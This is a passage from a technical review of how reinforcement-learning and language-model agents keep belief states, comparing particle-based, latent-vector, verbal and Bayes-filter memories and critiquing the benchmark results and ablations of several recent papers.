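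They also trained the network to locate a robot in a symmetric maze, where many positions produce the same readings. Its advantage over an ordinary LSTM grew with the size of the maze. In one run, the particles gathered around a wrong position by step 6, spread out again by step 22, and settled on the right one by step 26. An ordinary particle filter would rarely recover like this, because a particle can move only as the robot can. In the learned network, each particle is a memory of the whole input history, so it can return to a position it had left.

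However, these networks made predictions and didn't choose actions. They also averaged their particles before each prediction, which can hide differences between them. For example, if each particle is a single number, one at −1 and one at +1 have the same average as two at 0.

In a version for agents called DPFRL, Ma, Karkus and colleagues (2020), in *Discriminative Particle Filter Reinforcement Learning for Complex Partial Observations*, gave the agent the average along with extra features of the form

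M(v) = Σᵢ wᵢ · exp(v · hᵢ)

where the network learns which values of v to use. With v = 1, the particles at −1 and +1 give 1.54 and those at 0 give 1, so the agent can tell the two cases apart. Unlike DVRL, DPFRL doesn't learn to predict whole images, which would include many details that don't affect the reward. Ma and colleagues report that it outperformed DVRL and recurrent agents on most of their tasks, which included blanked-out Atari games and navigation through scanned buildings.

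### The case for an ordinary recurrent network

These comparisons are informative only if the ordinary recurrent agents were well trained. Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov (2021) suspected that such agents often weren't. In *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs*, they carefully tuned a recurrent agent and ran it on 21 tasks that other researchers had used to test six specialized methods. Their agent did at least as well as the specialized method on 18 of them.

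VRM, one of the six methods, learns a probabilistic model of the world, as DVRL does. VRM's developers had tested it on eight simulated-robot tasks that hide either the robot's velocities or its positions. The tuned recurrent agent beat VRM on six of these tasks and trained five times faster.

Settings that seem minor had effects large enough to be easily mistaken for the benefit of a better memory. On a task with a four-legged robot that observes only positions, a different learning algorithm raised the recurrent agent's score from 311 to 2,124. On a task with a walking robot that observes only velocities, training on sequences of 5 steps instead of 64 raised the score from 121 to 264, enough to pass VRM. In two simple tasks, the agent failed to learn at all if the part that chooses actions shared a recurrent network with the part that estimates their value.

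DVRL's 2018 comparison with its recurrent baseline was fairly even, although Ni and colleagues list that baseline among those with a shared network. Both agents used the same learning algorithm, and the baseline had beaten earlier recurrent agents on most of the Atari games. Better training might have improved both. Ni and colleagues didn't run DVRL or the particle networks, so they didn't show that particles are useless. They also reported the version of their agent that did best on each set of tasks, which gives it some advantage.

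Many of their tasks may have had few hypotheses to keep. An agent that can't observe its velocity can work it out from two successive positions, so it is uncertain only briefly. In such a task, a short memory is enough, and a method designed to track competing hypotheses adds little.

### How LAMB works

Ding and colleagues returned to keeping hypotheses separate in October 2026 with LAMB, a memory for language-model agents. They object that every particle in DVRL and the particle networks has to store its own copy of the evidence all the hypotheses share. LAMB stores that evidence once, in a shared component c, and uses eight further vectors, δ₁ to δ₈, only for what differs between hypotheses. Each vector has 4,096 numbers, and each of the eight has a weight.

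When the agent receives a new observation, LAMB first checks how well each hypothesis predicted the outcome r of the last action. The evidence for hypothesis i is its log probability for that outcome minus the average over all K hypotheses:

εᵢ = ln pᵢ(r) − (1/K) · Σⱼ ln pⱼ(r)

In Tiger, the log probability of a sound from the left is ln 0.85 = −0.16 under "left" and ln 0.15 = −1.90 under "right", so the evidence is +0.87 for "left" and −0.87 for "right". A Bayes filter could use these numbers directly. If the hypotheses start with equal weights, multiplying each weight by exp(εᵢ) and rescaling gives 0.85 and 0.15.

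LAMB does something looser. It feeds εᵢ into a learned update of δᵢ, along with the new observation, and updates the shared component without consulting the hypotheses. A scoring network g then calculates new weights from the updated vectors:

wᵢ = exp g(c, δᵢ) / Σⱼ exp g(c, δⱼ)

The old weights don't appear in this formula, so the new ones match Bayes' rule only if the network has learned to make them do so. Training encourages this by having the memory predict facts about the simulated world, such as where an object is. The predicted probability of a set of facts y₁ to y_Q is

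p(y₁ … y_Q) = Σᵢ wᵢ · Πq p(yq | c, δᵢ)

Each hypothesis predicts all the facts before LAMB averages over hypotheses, so the memory can represent that a mug is either in the cabinet or in the sink, but not in both. Ding and colleagues also prevent the training signal for actions from changing the hypotheses' weights, but they don't report how accurate those weights are.

The agent is Qwen3-8B, an open language model with 8 billion parameters. LAMB gives it twelve vectors in place of the interaction history, four from the shared component and one for each hypothesis. To indicate each hypothesis's weight wᵢ, LAMB adds a learned vector multiplied by ln wᵢ, which is −0.03 for a weight of 0.97 and −3.5 for a weight of 0.03. The language model therefore receives the hypotheses separately and can compare them before it acts.

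### LAMB's results

Ding and colleagues tested LAMB in four simulated environments. ALFWorld consists of household tasks described in text, such as finding a bowl and examining it under a lamp. ScienceWorld consists of simple laboratory experiments. In BabyAI, the agent follows instructions in a grid of rooms, and Crafter is a survival game with 22 achievements. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed for ALFWorld (within 30 actions) and ScienceWorld, and the average percentage of goals reached for BabyAI and Crafter.

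| Agent | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | BabyAI | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMB | 92.5 | 83.5 | 89.6 | 58.6 |
| PABU, with a text record | 86.5 | 61.5 | 89.6 | 32.3 |
| AgentEvol, with the raw history | 88.0 | 39.5 | 89.2 | 39.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained, with the full history | 62.5 | 40.5 | 81.8 | 6.8 |
| Gemini-3-Flash, with the full history | 97.5 | 72.5 | 86.3 | 50.9 |

Among the agents trained for these environments, LAMB has a large lead on ScienceWorld, where it completed 44 more of the 200 tasks than PABU. Its lead on Crafter is also large but was measured over only ten games. On BabyAI, it matches PABU.

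On ALFWorld, Gemini-3-Flash, a fast commercial model from 2025, completed 195 of the 200 tasks without training on the benchmark, while LAMB completed 185. Ding and colleagues' claim that LAMB "decisively outperforms" commercial models that are given the full history is therefore false for this benchmark. A capable enough language model can evidently solve these tasks from a plain transcript, without a special memory for hypotheses.

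LAMB's clearer advantage is efficiency. Its memory takes up twelve places in the input however long the task lasts. On ALFWorld, it used about 4,000 input tokens per task, compared with 5,000 for PABU and 19,000 for AgentEvol. It took 18.5 seconds per task, which was faster than PABU's 42 but slower than AgentEvol's 12.3.

On ALFWorld, about 16% of LAMB's actions were redundant, such as looking again in a place it had already searched, compared with 34% of PABU's. PABU often repeated actions that had already failed, while LAMB never did. On ScienceWorld, however, PABU had the lower rate of redundant actions, at 4.7% compared with LAMB's 9.5%.

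None of these comparisons isolates the effect of keeping hypotheses separate. LAMB differs from PABU and AgentEvol in both its training and the form of its memory.

### Removing the rival hypotheses

Ding and colleagues ran six ablations on the 200 ALFWorld tasks, each time removing one part of the system and training it again.

| Version | Success within 30 steps | Success within 50 steps | Average steps |
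|---|---|---|---|
| Full LAMB | 92.5% | 95.5% | 13.9 |
| Without the shared component | 91.5% | 93.5% | 15.4 |
| Without training on outcomes | 88.5% | 94.0% | 16.2 |
| Without training on simulator facts | 86.5% | 92.0% | 16.7 |
| Without the eight hypotheses | 86.0% | 90.5% | 17.0 |
| Without any memory input | 80.0% | 82.0% | 19.1 |
| Twelve unstructured memory vectors | 46.5% | 51.5% | 31.4 |

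Removing the eight hypotheses lowers success within 50 steps by 5 percentage points, or ten tasks. If we treat the two results as independent samples, the 95% confidence interval for this loss is about 0 to 10 points. Success within 30 steps falls by 6.5 points, with an interval of about 0.5 to 12.5. Comparing the results task by task might narrow these intervals. However, the intervals don't account for variation between training runs, and Ding and colleagues report no repeat runs.

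Besides removing rival hypotheses, the ablation reduces how much the agent can store, because it takes away eight of the twelve memory vectors the language model receives. An agent with only the hypothesis vectors succeeded on 93.5% of tasks within 50 steps, and one with only the shared component succeeded on 90.5%. Either part can evidently largely substitute for the other, as we would expect if the eight vectors were partly serving as extra storage for ordinary facts.

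A fairer test would average all eight vectors before passing the result to the language model, while filling the same number of input positions. Ding and colleagues argue that averaging would blend incompatible hypotheses, but they don't test this in their ablations.

The version with twelve unstructured vectors comes closest, and the paper presents that version's 44-point loss as support for LAMB's design. But it scored 30 points lower than an agent with no memory input, which succeeded on 82% of tasks. A language model can learn to ignore twelve useless vectors, so this version's training probably failed. The result may show that LAMB's structure makes a latent memory easier to train, which would be useful, but it doesn't show how well a successfully trained memory without separate hypotheses could perform.

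The trained Qwen3-8B agent with the full history is a weak baseline, like the one in Ni and colleagues' study, and a weak baseline can make a new memory look better than it is. The agent completed 62.5% of ALFWorld tasks within 30 steps. The version of LAMB with no memory input completed 80%, although it uses the same language model and had less information.

ALFWorld may also be a poor test of whether keeping rival hypotheses helps. An agent that searches a drawer learns for certain whether the bowl is there, so it can track the remaining hypotheses with only a list of the places it has searched. The shared component can store that list. Ding and colleagues tested how well this component retains observations by training a probe to pick out an earlier observation from four candidates. The probe was right 99.5% of the time immediately afterward and 98.4% of the time eight steps later. Separate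 weights would matter more if the agent sometimes overlooked the bowl, because it would then have to compare a drawer it had searched once with a shelf it hadn't searched at all.

Adding more hypotheses didn't help either. In a separate test with less training data, Ding and colleagues varied the number of hypotheses together with the number of vectors from the shared component.

| Shared vectors | Hypotheses | Success within 30 steps | Success within 50 steps |
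|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 87.5% | 92.0% |
| 4 | 8 | 89.0% | 94.0% |
| 8 | 16 | 88.0% | 93.5% |

The largest difference in the table is four tasks out of 200. Perhaps ALFWorld seldom leaves more than four possibilities worth tracking, or perhaps the vectors don't correspond to distinct possibilities. A test with a single hypothesis vector would have helped distinguish these explanations.

Some evidence suggests that the eight vectors differ. Ding and colleagues fed each one to the language model alone and recorded the ten words it made most likely. On average, two vectors shared about three of the ten words. But vectors can differ without describing rival states of the world, and this check covered only twelve situations. A stronger check would be to change the weights of two hypotheses during a task and see whether the agent searches a different place.

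LAMB's training also uses the true facts that the memory has to predict, which the simulator supplies. Without them, success within 30 steps falls by 6 points, almost as much as it does without the hypotheses. The trained agent doesn't need these facts, but a developer training it on a real website or in a real kitchen would need another source for them.

### Memories that use a single vector

The designers of some other recent systems describe the latent memory as a belief but don't give each hypothesis its own vector. In *From Tokens to Latent States* (AAAI 2026), Li, Sun and colleagues use an existing language model as the memory of an agent that sees images. They compare a belief state to the probabilities a language model assigns to the next word. Their system, ELSLLM, converts each action and observation into a vector like those the language model uses for words, then replaces that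 vector with a weighted average of the model's word vectors. The language model, which they don't train further, reads the resulting sequence and outputs one vector per step for the agent to act on.

The weights in this average depend on a setting β. At β = 0, the system averages all the word vectors equally, and at very high values of β it picks the closest one. This resembles the choice between averaging hypotheses and keeping only the most likely one, but here the options are vocabulary words, which the method does not make correspond to possible states of the agent's world.

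Li and colleagues report that ELSLLM learned to navigate random mazes about as quickly as an agent with no memory and reached a higher final success rate. The mazes were between 5 and 25 cells wide, and the agent saw a 9 × 9 area around itself. An agent with an LSTM memory did worse than the one with no memory, which they attribute partly to a limited training budget. ELSLLM's lead over the LSTM is therefore further evidence that recurrent memories are hard to train, but it is little evidence about whether keeping hypotheses separate helps.

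The robot controller that Bagaria and colleagues built in February 2026 also has a single belief vector, with 256 numbers. On a task in which a robot picks up and places two objects, one after the other, they measured how much each part of the controller contributed, including the random variable meant to keep possible futures from merging.

| Version | Success in 40 episodes |
|---|---|
| Controller without the belief | 32.5% |
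| With a belief but no random variable | 57.5% |
| With the random variable as well | 62.5% |
| With a specially trained image encoder as well | 77.5% |

Most of the 45-point gain comes from having a memory at all and from the image encoder. The random variable adds 5 points, or two episodes out of 40, which could easily be chance. It might have added more if Bagaria and colleagues had introduced it after the encoder, but they didn't test that order.

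They did find that different draws of the random variable lead to different predicted futures from the same belief, so the model can represent more than one outcome. But the robot had little need for this ability in the task. After it placed the first object, that object was out of the camera's view, and the robot had to avoid picking up a similar one by mistake. To do this, it had to remember what it had already done, and a memory with a single correct hypothesis could record that just as well.

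## Should a language agent get its belief in words or in numbers?

Nobody can read the hypotheses in a latent memory directly, and a developer who uses a commercial language model usually can't add vectors to its input. Many developers therefore put the agent's belief in the prompt as text. The language model can rewrite a summary after every step or attach a level of certainty to each claim, or a separate program can calculate probabilities and insert them into the prompt.

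### Rewriting a summary at every step

Lidayan, Bjorner and colleagues (2025), in *ABBEL*, built an agent that calls its language model twice per step:

1. The model receives the task instructions, its old belief, its last action and the new observation, and writes a new belief.
2. The model then receives only the instructions and the new belief, and chooses an action.

The agent never sees its earlier actions and observations again. In one game of Wordle, where the secret word is GUARD, the agent starts a turn believing that the word contains R, but not in second place, and has no C, O, N or Y. It guesses STARE and learns that A and R are in the right places and that S, T and E are not in the word. Its new belief excludes all seven letters and puts A third and R fourth.

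This belief contains no probabilities and doesn't need any. Feedback in Wordle is never wrong, so every word either fits the clues or is impossible. If all words are equally likely at the start, those that still fit remain equally likely, and the list of clues determines the exact distribution. But in Tiger, a sound never rules out a door, so the agent has to record how strong the evidence is as well as which door it favors.

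Lidayan and colleagues tested three language models on six tasks, including Wordle, Twenty Questions, a murder mystery and a simulated customer-service call, with 40 games per task. On most tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro did at least as well with only its belief as with the full history. DeepSeek R1 and V3 usually did worse with only their beliefs, especially when the observations were long and unstructured.

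A game of Mastermind, in which the player has to find a four-digit code, shows how such a belief can fail. R1's belief allowed twelve codes, including the right one, 4518. R1 guessed 4517 and learned that three digits were correct and in place, which should have left 4518, 4527 and 4537. But R1 also relied on feedback for a guess it had never made, and its new belief contained only 4527 and 4537. If it now tries 4527, the feedback will contradict both codes. An agent with the full history could then work out the answer again, but R1 has only its faulty summary.

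An agent can also get stuck even when its belief is accurate. In the customer-service task, the simulated customer sometimes answered "I'm not sure". The agent had learned nothing about the fault, so it left its belief unchanged and asked the same question again. An agent that chooses its actions using only its belief tends to repeat itself like this unless the belief also records that the question failed.

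Training reduces some of these errors. Lidayan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on a combination lock with three different digits, and rewarded it for writing correct beliefs as well as for opening the lock. To grade a belief, they used another language model to convert it into a list of possible digits for each position, then compared that list with the correct answer. The trained agent did about 20% better than one trained with the full history.

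That check can miss connections between positions. Suppose the agent tries 0-1-2 and learns that 0 is in the combination but not first, and that 1 and 2 are not in it. The 0 must be second or third, which leaves 84 combinations. Separate lists of possible digits for the three positions would allow 294, because they don't require a 0 anywhere.

For tasks where nobody can calculate the correct belief, they used a different reward:

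log p(o | b, a, b′)

This reward is the log probability that the model assigns to the latest observation o, given the old belief b, the action a and the new belief b′. It favors beliefs that retain what the agent just observed, but an agent could score well by copying the observation without drawing any conclusion from it. On a programming task in which the agent questions a simulated user, the reward raised the share of tests passed from 38% to 46% halfway through training. By the end, agents trained with and without it both passed about 46%. An agent with the full history passed 53% but used twice as much memory.

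The verbal summary helped most clearly on a long question-answering task. After training on pairs of questions, the agent answered 16 questions using a search tool. It got 3.57 exactly right on average, compared with 3.06 for an agent with the full history. Its longest input and output together were about 1,000 tokens, compared with 9,600 for the full-history agent. With only two questions, it did slightly worse than the full-history agent. Its belief in this task was mostly a list of answers found and questions still open, so the gain probably came from a shorter prompt rather than better handling of rival hypotheses.

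PABU, the text record that Jiang and colleagues designed, has fixed fields instead of a free-form summary. In a sample turn, the agent has to clean a knife and put it on the dining table. The record gives the current stage as "find the knife" and includes the latest observation, a cabinet containing only a sponge. It also lists the drawer and three cabinets the agent has tried, and so shows which hypotheses about the knife's location the agent has eliminated. In a single call, the model decides that the latest observation isn't worth saving, keeps the stage unchanged and goes to the dining table.

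On eight tasks from a benchmark called AgentGym, PABU succeeded 81.0% of the time, while the best earlier agent trained on the same collection of examples succeeded 65.4% of the time. Jiang and colleagues' own ablation on the household tasks of ALFWorld shows that most of the gain there came from changing the training examples:

| Actions in the training examples | Memory | Success | Input tokens |
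|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Full history | 48.5% | 1.67 million |
| Only those that advance the task | Full history | 80.5% | 1.39 million |
| Unhelpful ones replaced by the next useful one | Full history | 84.5% | 1.02 million |
| The same replacements | PABU's record | 90.0% | 0.50 million |

Better examples raised success by 36 points, and the record raised it by 5.5. The record also halved the input tokens, a more certain benefit than its small gain in success.

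### Adding labels or probabilities

Singh, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-BRACE*, object that a summary usually commits to one account of the world. Their agent uses two language models. After each observation, a belief model writes a list of short claims and labels each one confirmed, almost certain, probable, possible, unlikely, doubtful or unknown. The second model reads the goal, the list and the latest observation, and chooses an action.

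In Tiger, such an agent could label "the tiger is behind the left door" as probable after one sound from the left and almost certain after two. A sound from the right would then return the label to probable. If the model learned to move one label per sound, the six graded labels could represent leads from two sounds on the right to three on the left. That is enough to follow the best rule for a penalty of 100, but not to also represent the lead of four required for a penalty of 1,000. If the model used "almost certain" for leads of both two and three, the label would no longer determine how far to lower it after a sound from the other side.

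The training signal for the belief model is

reward = format × ¼ × (consistency + correctness + diversity + success)

Here format is zero if the output has the wrong structure, and success depends on whether the agent eventually completes the task. Consistency measures whether the claims follow from the observations, and correctness measures whether they match the simulator's true state. Diversity is higher when the model uses a wider range of labels, which discourages it from calling everything confirmed but can also penalize accurate labels. Once an agent has explored the whole house, "confirmed" may be right for every claim, and a list with only one label has the lowest possible diversity.

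Singh and colleagues trained their agents on one kind of text adventure, Quest, and tested them on Quest and two other kinds. The table shows the percentage of games won.

| Agent | Qwen2.5-3B, average | Qwen3-4B, Quest | Qwen3-4B, Treasure | Qwen3-4B, Cooking | Qwen3-4B, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 4.7 | 61.5 | 65.0 | 69.5 | 65.3 |
| Trained to choose actions directly | 58.3 | 74.0 | 72.5 | 75.5 | 74.0 |
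| PABU | 59.5 | 82.2 | 73.5 | 32.5 | 62.7 |
| Agent-BRACE | 72.8 | 88.0 | 81.0 | 69.0 | 79.3 |

Agent-BRACE has the best average with both language models, but with the larger one it does worse on Cooking than the agent trained to choose actions directly, and no better than the untrained model. Its lead on the other games can't be credited to the labels alone, because it also has a separate belief model that first learned from examples written by GPT-5.4 mini and then received rewards based on the true state. Singh and colleagues report that success falls with a less expressive set of labels, which is better evidence that degrees of certainty help.

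*Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses numbers instead of labels in agents that remember across many sessions. Suppose a tool, API X, times out several times. An ordinary memory may store "API X failed", after which the agent avoids the tool and never finds out that it works again. The paper's system, BeliefMem, stores several candidate explanations, such as a permanent failure and a temporary limit on requests. When the agent next looks up API X, it receives all the candidates with their numbers and may decide to try again.

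A language model proposes the candidates and judges how strongly each observation supports them, on a scale Δ from 0 to 1. A program then updates each supported candidate's number p:

p′ = min(1 − (1 − p)(1 − Δ), 0.99)

If an observation supports a competing candidate, the program lowers p to 0.25. BeliefMem caps p at 0.99, so the agent never stores a claim as certain and avoids the problem of a Bayes filter that has rounded 0.85 up to 1.

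However, BeliefMem's numbers are not probabilities of rival hypotheses, as Liao and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose each timeout supports both explanations with strength 0.5. After three timeouts, both explanations have a score of 0.875, and after seven both reach the cap of 0.99. If the two explanations predict timeouts equally well, Bayes' rule leaves the odds between them unchanged however many timeouts occur. BeliefMem keeps both explanations, but the agent could easily read 0.99 as strong evidence that the tool is broken.

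The rule for competing candidates can do more harm. Suppose BeliefMem tracks the tiger and treats each sound as evidence of strength 0.85:

| Sounds so far | BeliefMem, "left" | BeliefMem, "right" | Correct belief in "left" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.85 | Not stored | 0.85 |
| Left, left | 0.98 | Not stored | 0.97 |
| Left, left, right | 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

One conflicting sound reverses the belief, and an agent that then opened the left-hand door would have an expected payoff of −83.5. The rule makes more sense for facts that change, such as a user's address, where the latest statement should usually replace earlier ones. A Bayes filter distinguishes facts that change from facts that don't in its prediction step, which specifies how likely each fact is to have changed.

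Liao and colleagues report that their system had the best average results among the memory systems they compared on ALFWorld and on LoCoMo, a set of questions about long conversations of up to 35 sessions. But BeliefMem and Agent-BRACE both scored poorly when Ding and colleagues reran them to compare them with LAMB. Researchers often tune their own system more carefully than its rivals, so we can't tell from either set of results how good these designs are.

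### Calculating the probabilities outside the model

Chattopadhayay and Halder take the updating away from the language model altogether. Their Belief-State Engine works as follows:

1. The program receives the last action and the new observation, and updates the probabilities with a Bayes filter.
2. It writes the probabilities into a prompt that also contains the goal, the payoffs and the available actions.
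3. The language model reads this prompt, without any history, and chooses an action.

After one sound from the left in the Tiger problem, the prompt gives a probability of 0.8500 that the tiger is on the left and 0.1500 that it is on the right. The prompt also includes an instruction to maximize expected immediate reward. A model that followed this instruction exactly would use the rule of two and would not need to plan ahead.

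GPT-4o came close to doing so. Each game started with a free sound. After that, the rule of two needs 1.68 more sounds on average and finds the safe door 97% of the time. The table compares GPT-4o's results with those of two other agents that used the same model. One received only the latest sound, and the other received a verbal belief that the model had written itself.

| | Latest sound only | Verbal belief | Calculated probabilities |
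|---|---|---|---|
| Safe door found | 32 of 40 | 32 of 40 | 38 of 40 |
| Average times listened | 0 | 0 | 1.45 |
| Average return | −12.00 | −12.00 | 3.06 |
| Brier score | 0.325 | 0.500 | 0.234 |

Chattopadhayay and Halder conclude that a belief has to be probabilistic to help, but another difference between their prompts may explain the result. The filter uses the 85% accuracy of hearing, while the prompts for the other two agents omit this figure. Without it, a model can't work out when to listen again, whether it writes its belief in words or in numbers. GPT-4o may have recognized the standard Tiger problem from its training data, but the experiment doesn't test this.

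The Brier scores don't show that the model with calculated probabilities was better calibrated, either. The verbal agent's score of 0.500 is what a uniform guess gets. The analysis recorded a uniform belief whenever it couldn't extract probabilities from the text, so this score may reflect a failure to read the agent's answers. The agent with only the latest sound stated no belief, so its score of 0.325 evidently comes from a Bayes filter running alongside it. A belief of 0.85 gets that score if it is right 32 times and wrong 8 times.

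The probabilities probably do help, but further runs suggest a benefit closer to 5 points than the 15 in the main comparison. In a repeat with the same prompt and settings, GPT-4o found the safe door in 21 of 25 games, or 84% instead of 95%. It succeeded in 23 of 25 with a version of the engine that left out the prediction step, which makes no difference in a game that ends when a door opens. Across the three runs, it succeeded 91% of the time, with an average return of −1.3. An agent that opens a door after the free sound should succeed 85% of the time, for an average of −6.5.

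All three 95% confidence intervals for return include zero, and the engine's runs from −4.41 to 8.24. Chattopadhayay and Halder also write, incorrectly, that the engine's is the only one that excludes zero.

### The network task

The second experiment simulates a security test on a network of six computers, each equally likely to be vulnerable or hardened. The agent can scan a computer or try to break into it. A scan loses 0.5 points and may give a wrong result. A break-in attempt earns 20 points if it succeeds and loses 5 if it fails.

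| | Latest scan only | Verbal belief | Calculated probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average return | −5.40 | 7.87 | −2.80 |
| 95% interval | −17.4 to 7.0 | −5.2 to 21.1 | −16.0 to 10.7 |
| Computers broken into | 1.95 | 2.45 | 2.53 |
| Brier score | 0.880 | 0.779 | 0.908 |

The intervals overlap too much to rank the agents by return, though the verbal agent has the highest average. It also has the best Brier score, which is surprising because no other method that uses the same observations can beat a Bayes filter with a correct model on average. The verbal agent may have chosen more informative scans or been lucky, but it may also have used information that the filter didn't use.

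The filter treats the result of every action except a scan as uninformative, so a failed attempt to break in doesn't change its belief. Suppose a scan wrongly flags a hardened computer as vulnerable. The filter raises the probability of "vulnerable" from 0.5 to 0.895, at which an attempt has an expected value of 17.4 points. The attempt fails, but the probability stays at 0.895. The language model sees no history, so its input still favors another attempt. This is the same loop as in the customer-service task, but here the belief is in precise numbers.

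That probably explains much of the poor performance. Only 14% of the attempts by the agent with calculated probabilities succeeded, although half the computers are vulnerable on average. Simply trying each computer once and then waiting does far better than any of the three agents. Before any scan, an attempt is worth 0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 5 = 7.5 points. If attempts on vulnerable computers always succeed, this rule earns about 39 points on average under the paper's discounting.

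The task has 64 states, but the computers are independent and their condition never changes, so six probabilities, one per computer, describe the whole distribution. The prompt gives the model these six probabilities, so the task doesn't test whether an agent can use a complicated belief.

In their abstract, Chattopadhayay and Halder describe a much larger study than the one they ran. They mention six baselines, ten ablations and a replication on an open model that "confirms" the effect. In the body of the paper, they explain that the full plan was too expensive and that they didn't run the replication. They count three of the six baselines as completed, but one is the Belief-State Engine itself, so they ran only two. They completed three of the ten ablations.

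The Tiger result shows that GPT-4o acts more sensibly when a program does the updating for it, but not that it needs numbers or both hypotheses. Two of the missing ablations would have tested this. One would have shown the model only the most likely state, and the other would have described the filter's own probabilities in words, so that only the format differed.

### Where the model of the world comes from

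A Bayes filter requires the probability of each observation in each state. Someone who runs a network scanner may have measured its error rates, but nobody has a table of how often customers with a faulty router say "I'm not sure". ABBEL, PABU, Agent-BRACE and BeliefMem avoid this requirement by relying on the language model's general knowledge each time they update the belief. That knowledge is broad but implicit, so mistakes in it are hard to correct.

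A developer could instead have the language model estimate the probabilities and let a program do the arithmetic. Chattopadhayay and Halder suggest that a language model's knowledge could supply the missing model. But an exact calculation from a bad estimate can still lead to a bad decision. If the language model estimates that hearing in Tiger is 95% accurate, opening a door after one sound appears to be worth 4.5 points instead of −6.5, so an agent told to maximize its immediate reward opens it. This agent has kept both hypotheses and updated them by Bayes' rule, but it acts the same as one that dropped a hypothesis after the first sound.

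The filter can also treat the unknown error rate as part of the hidden state, an approach that Chattopadhayay and Halder mention but don't test. Suppose hearing is equally likely to be 85% or 65% accurate, which gives four hypotheses instead of two. After two sounds from the left, the probability that the tiger is on the left is 0.89, compared with 0.97 if the agent were sure of the higher accuracy. Opening a door is now worth −2.4, so the agent should keep listening. However, this approach makes the belief larger, and it soon becomes impractical if many error rates are unknown.

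### The case for Bayes-consistent orchestration

Papamarkou and colleagues avoid some of this difficulty by limiting the explicit belief to the orchestrator, the software that chooses the next tool or model. They argue that it should be "Bayes-consistent", meaning it should update its probabilities by Bayes' rule and choose calls by their expected value.

Suppose a coding model has written a patch that is 90% likely to be correct. Installing a correct patch earns 10 points and installing a faulty one loses 100, so installing it now has an expected value of −1 point. Running a test loses 1 point, but the test passes every correct patch and catches 80% of faulty ones. If the orchestrator runs the test and installs the patch only if it passes, the expected value is 0.9 × 10 − 0.02 × 100 − 1 = 6 points. To see that the test is worthwhile, the orchestrator only needs to know how likely the patch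 is to be correct, not what might be wrong with it.

Papamarkou and colleagues consider the objection that explicit beliefs oversimplify. Their proposal partly avoids this problem, because the orchestrator's belief has to cover only what affects the next call, and everything else can stay in the language model's text.

But even a small belief can leave out something that matters to the decision. Suppose the orchestrator runs the same test twice and treats the results as independent. After two passes, it calculates a 99.6% probability that the patch is correct. If the test always misses the same kinds of fault, the second pass adds no information and the correct figure is still 97.8%. With a penalty of 1,000 for a faulty patch, the orchestrator would value installation at +5.5 when it is worth −12. An orchestrator can make the same mistake by asking one language model the same question several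 times and counting each answer as independent evidence.

This objection applies to verbal beliefs too. A note that "two tests passed" can also lead a reader to count the evidence twice. But with an explicit calculation, an engineer can find the independence assumption in the code and remove it. Papamarkou and colleagues' position is therefore most convincing for repeated decisions with measurable error rates, such as whether to run a test or ask a person for approval. It is weaker when the hard part is thinking of the right hypotheses.

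### When the true state is not on the list

Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the hypotheses on the list, so one of them can look nearly certain even if all of them are wrong. Suppose the agent's hearing in Tiger has broken, and each sound seems to come from the left or the right with equal probability. The agent's list contains only "left" and "right", both of which assume that its hearing works. After four sounds on average, one side is two sounds ahead of the other. The agent is then 97% sure of the tiger's location, opens a door and is right half the time, for an expected payoff of −45. If the agent instead waits until one side is four sounds ahead, which takes 16 sounds on average, it becomes 99.9% sure but is still right only half the time.

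The Belief-State Engine has an alarm for a faulty model, but it triggers only when an observation has a probability of exactly zero under every hypothesis. In Tiger, both sounds are always possible, so the alarm would never go off. Chattopadhayay and Halder state that none of their guarantees hold if the model is wrong.

A better check is to compare how often the observations occur with how often the model predicts them. Two sounds from working hearing agree 74.5% of the time, so about 15 of 20 pairs should agree. With broken hearing, the expected number is 10. The agent can notice this difference without knowing what has gone wrong, as long as it has recorded the sounds.

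That record can matter even if the belief is a sufficient statistic, because a belief is sufficient only for the hypotheses it covers. "Left, left" and "left, right, left, left" both give a belief of 0.97 that the tiger is on the left if the agent assumes that its hearing works. If the agent then adds a 10% initial chance that its hearing is broken, the belief becomes 0.94 after the first sequence and 0.91 after the second, because the conflicting sounds make a fault more likely. Opening the right-hand door is worth 3.1 points on average in the first case and only 0.1 in the second. An agent that kept only the 0.97 can't tell which case it is in.

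Verbal beliefs can also rule out the truth. In one of Lidayan and colleagues' games of Twenty Questions, the answer was a waistcoat. After 15 questions, DeepSeek R1's belief described a strapless bridal top, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's described a short-sleeved shirt worn with a tuxedo. But Gemini also wrote that its leading idea had failed and that it no longer had a good candidate, which a list of probabilities adding up to 1 could not have expressed. It had also kept a numbered list of all 15 supposed facts, including the sleeves, so it could in principle have questioned them, but it planned to ask about embroidery instead.

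Developers can add an entry for "something else" to a list of hypotheses, but a Bayes filter then needs a probability for each observation under that entry. Assuming the observations are random works for a broken sensor, but it would poorly describe a clever opponent or a software fault that follows a pattern. New hypotheses are easier to add in BeliefMem because its candidates' numbers don't have to add up to 1, so the language model can introduce another explanation at any time without recalculating the rest.

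A language model is probably better at proposing a missing explanation, and a program is better at weighing it against the others. BeliefMem already divides the work roughly this way, but its update rule can reverse a well-supported belief after one conflicting observation. A Bayes filter could replace that rule if the agent kept a log of its observations. Each time the language model added a hypothesis, the program could then recalculate all the probabilities, starting from the first observation.

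## Do agents act on the beliefs they state, and can the statements be audited?

Writing down a belief helps an agent only if it then acts on what it wrote. Sin, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* that language models often write that several answers are still possible and then submit one of them anyway. They also found that training can largely stop this if the reward depends on the evidence the agent has gathered, whether or not its answer is right.

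### The cups puzzle

In one of their puzzles, a red cylinder is under one of four cups. On each turn, the agent can lift a cup or submit an answer. Before acting, it writes a belief line that lists the answers it still considers possible. Suppose it finds a green cylinder under cup 1 and nothing under cup 3. The red cylinder is then under cup 2 or cup 4, with equal probability. The correct line is "Possible: cups 2, 4", and the agent should lift another cup.

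An agent learns this poorly from a reward for the final answer, because guessing cup 4 earns the full reward half the time. Rewarding true beliefs has a similar problem. If a judge who knows the answer scores a line by the share of its claims that are true, "cups 2, 4" scores 1/2. "Cup 4" scores 1 or 0, which also averages 1/2, so the agent loses no reward on average by dropping a hypothesis too early.

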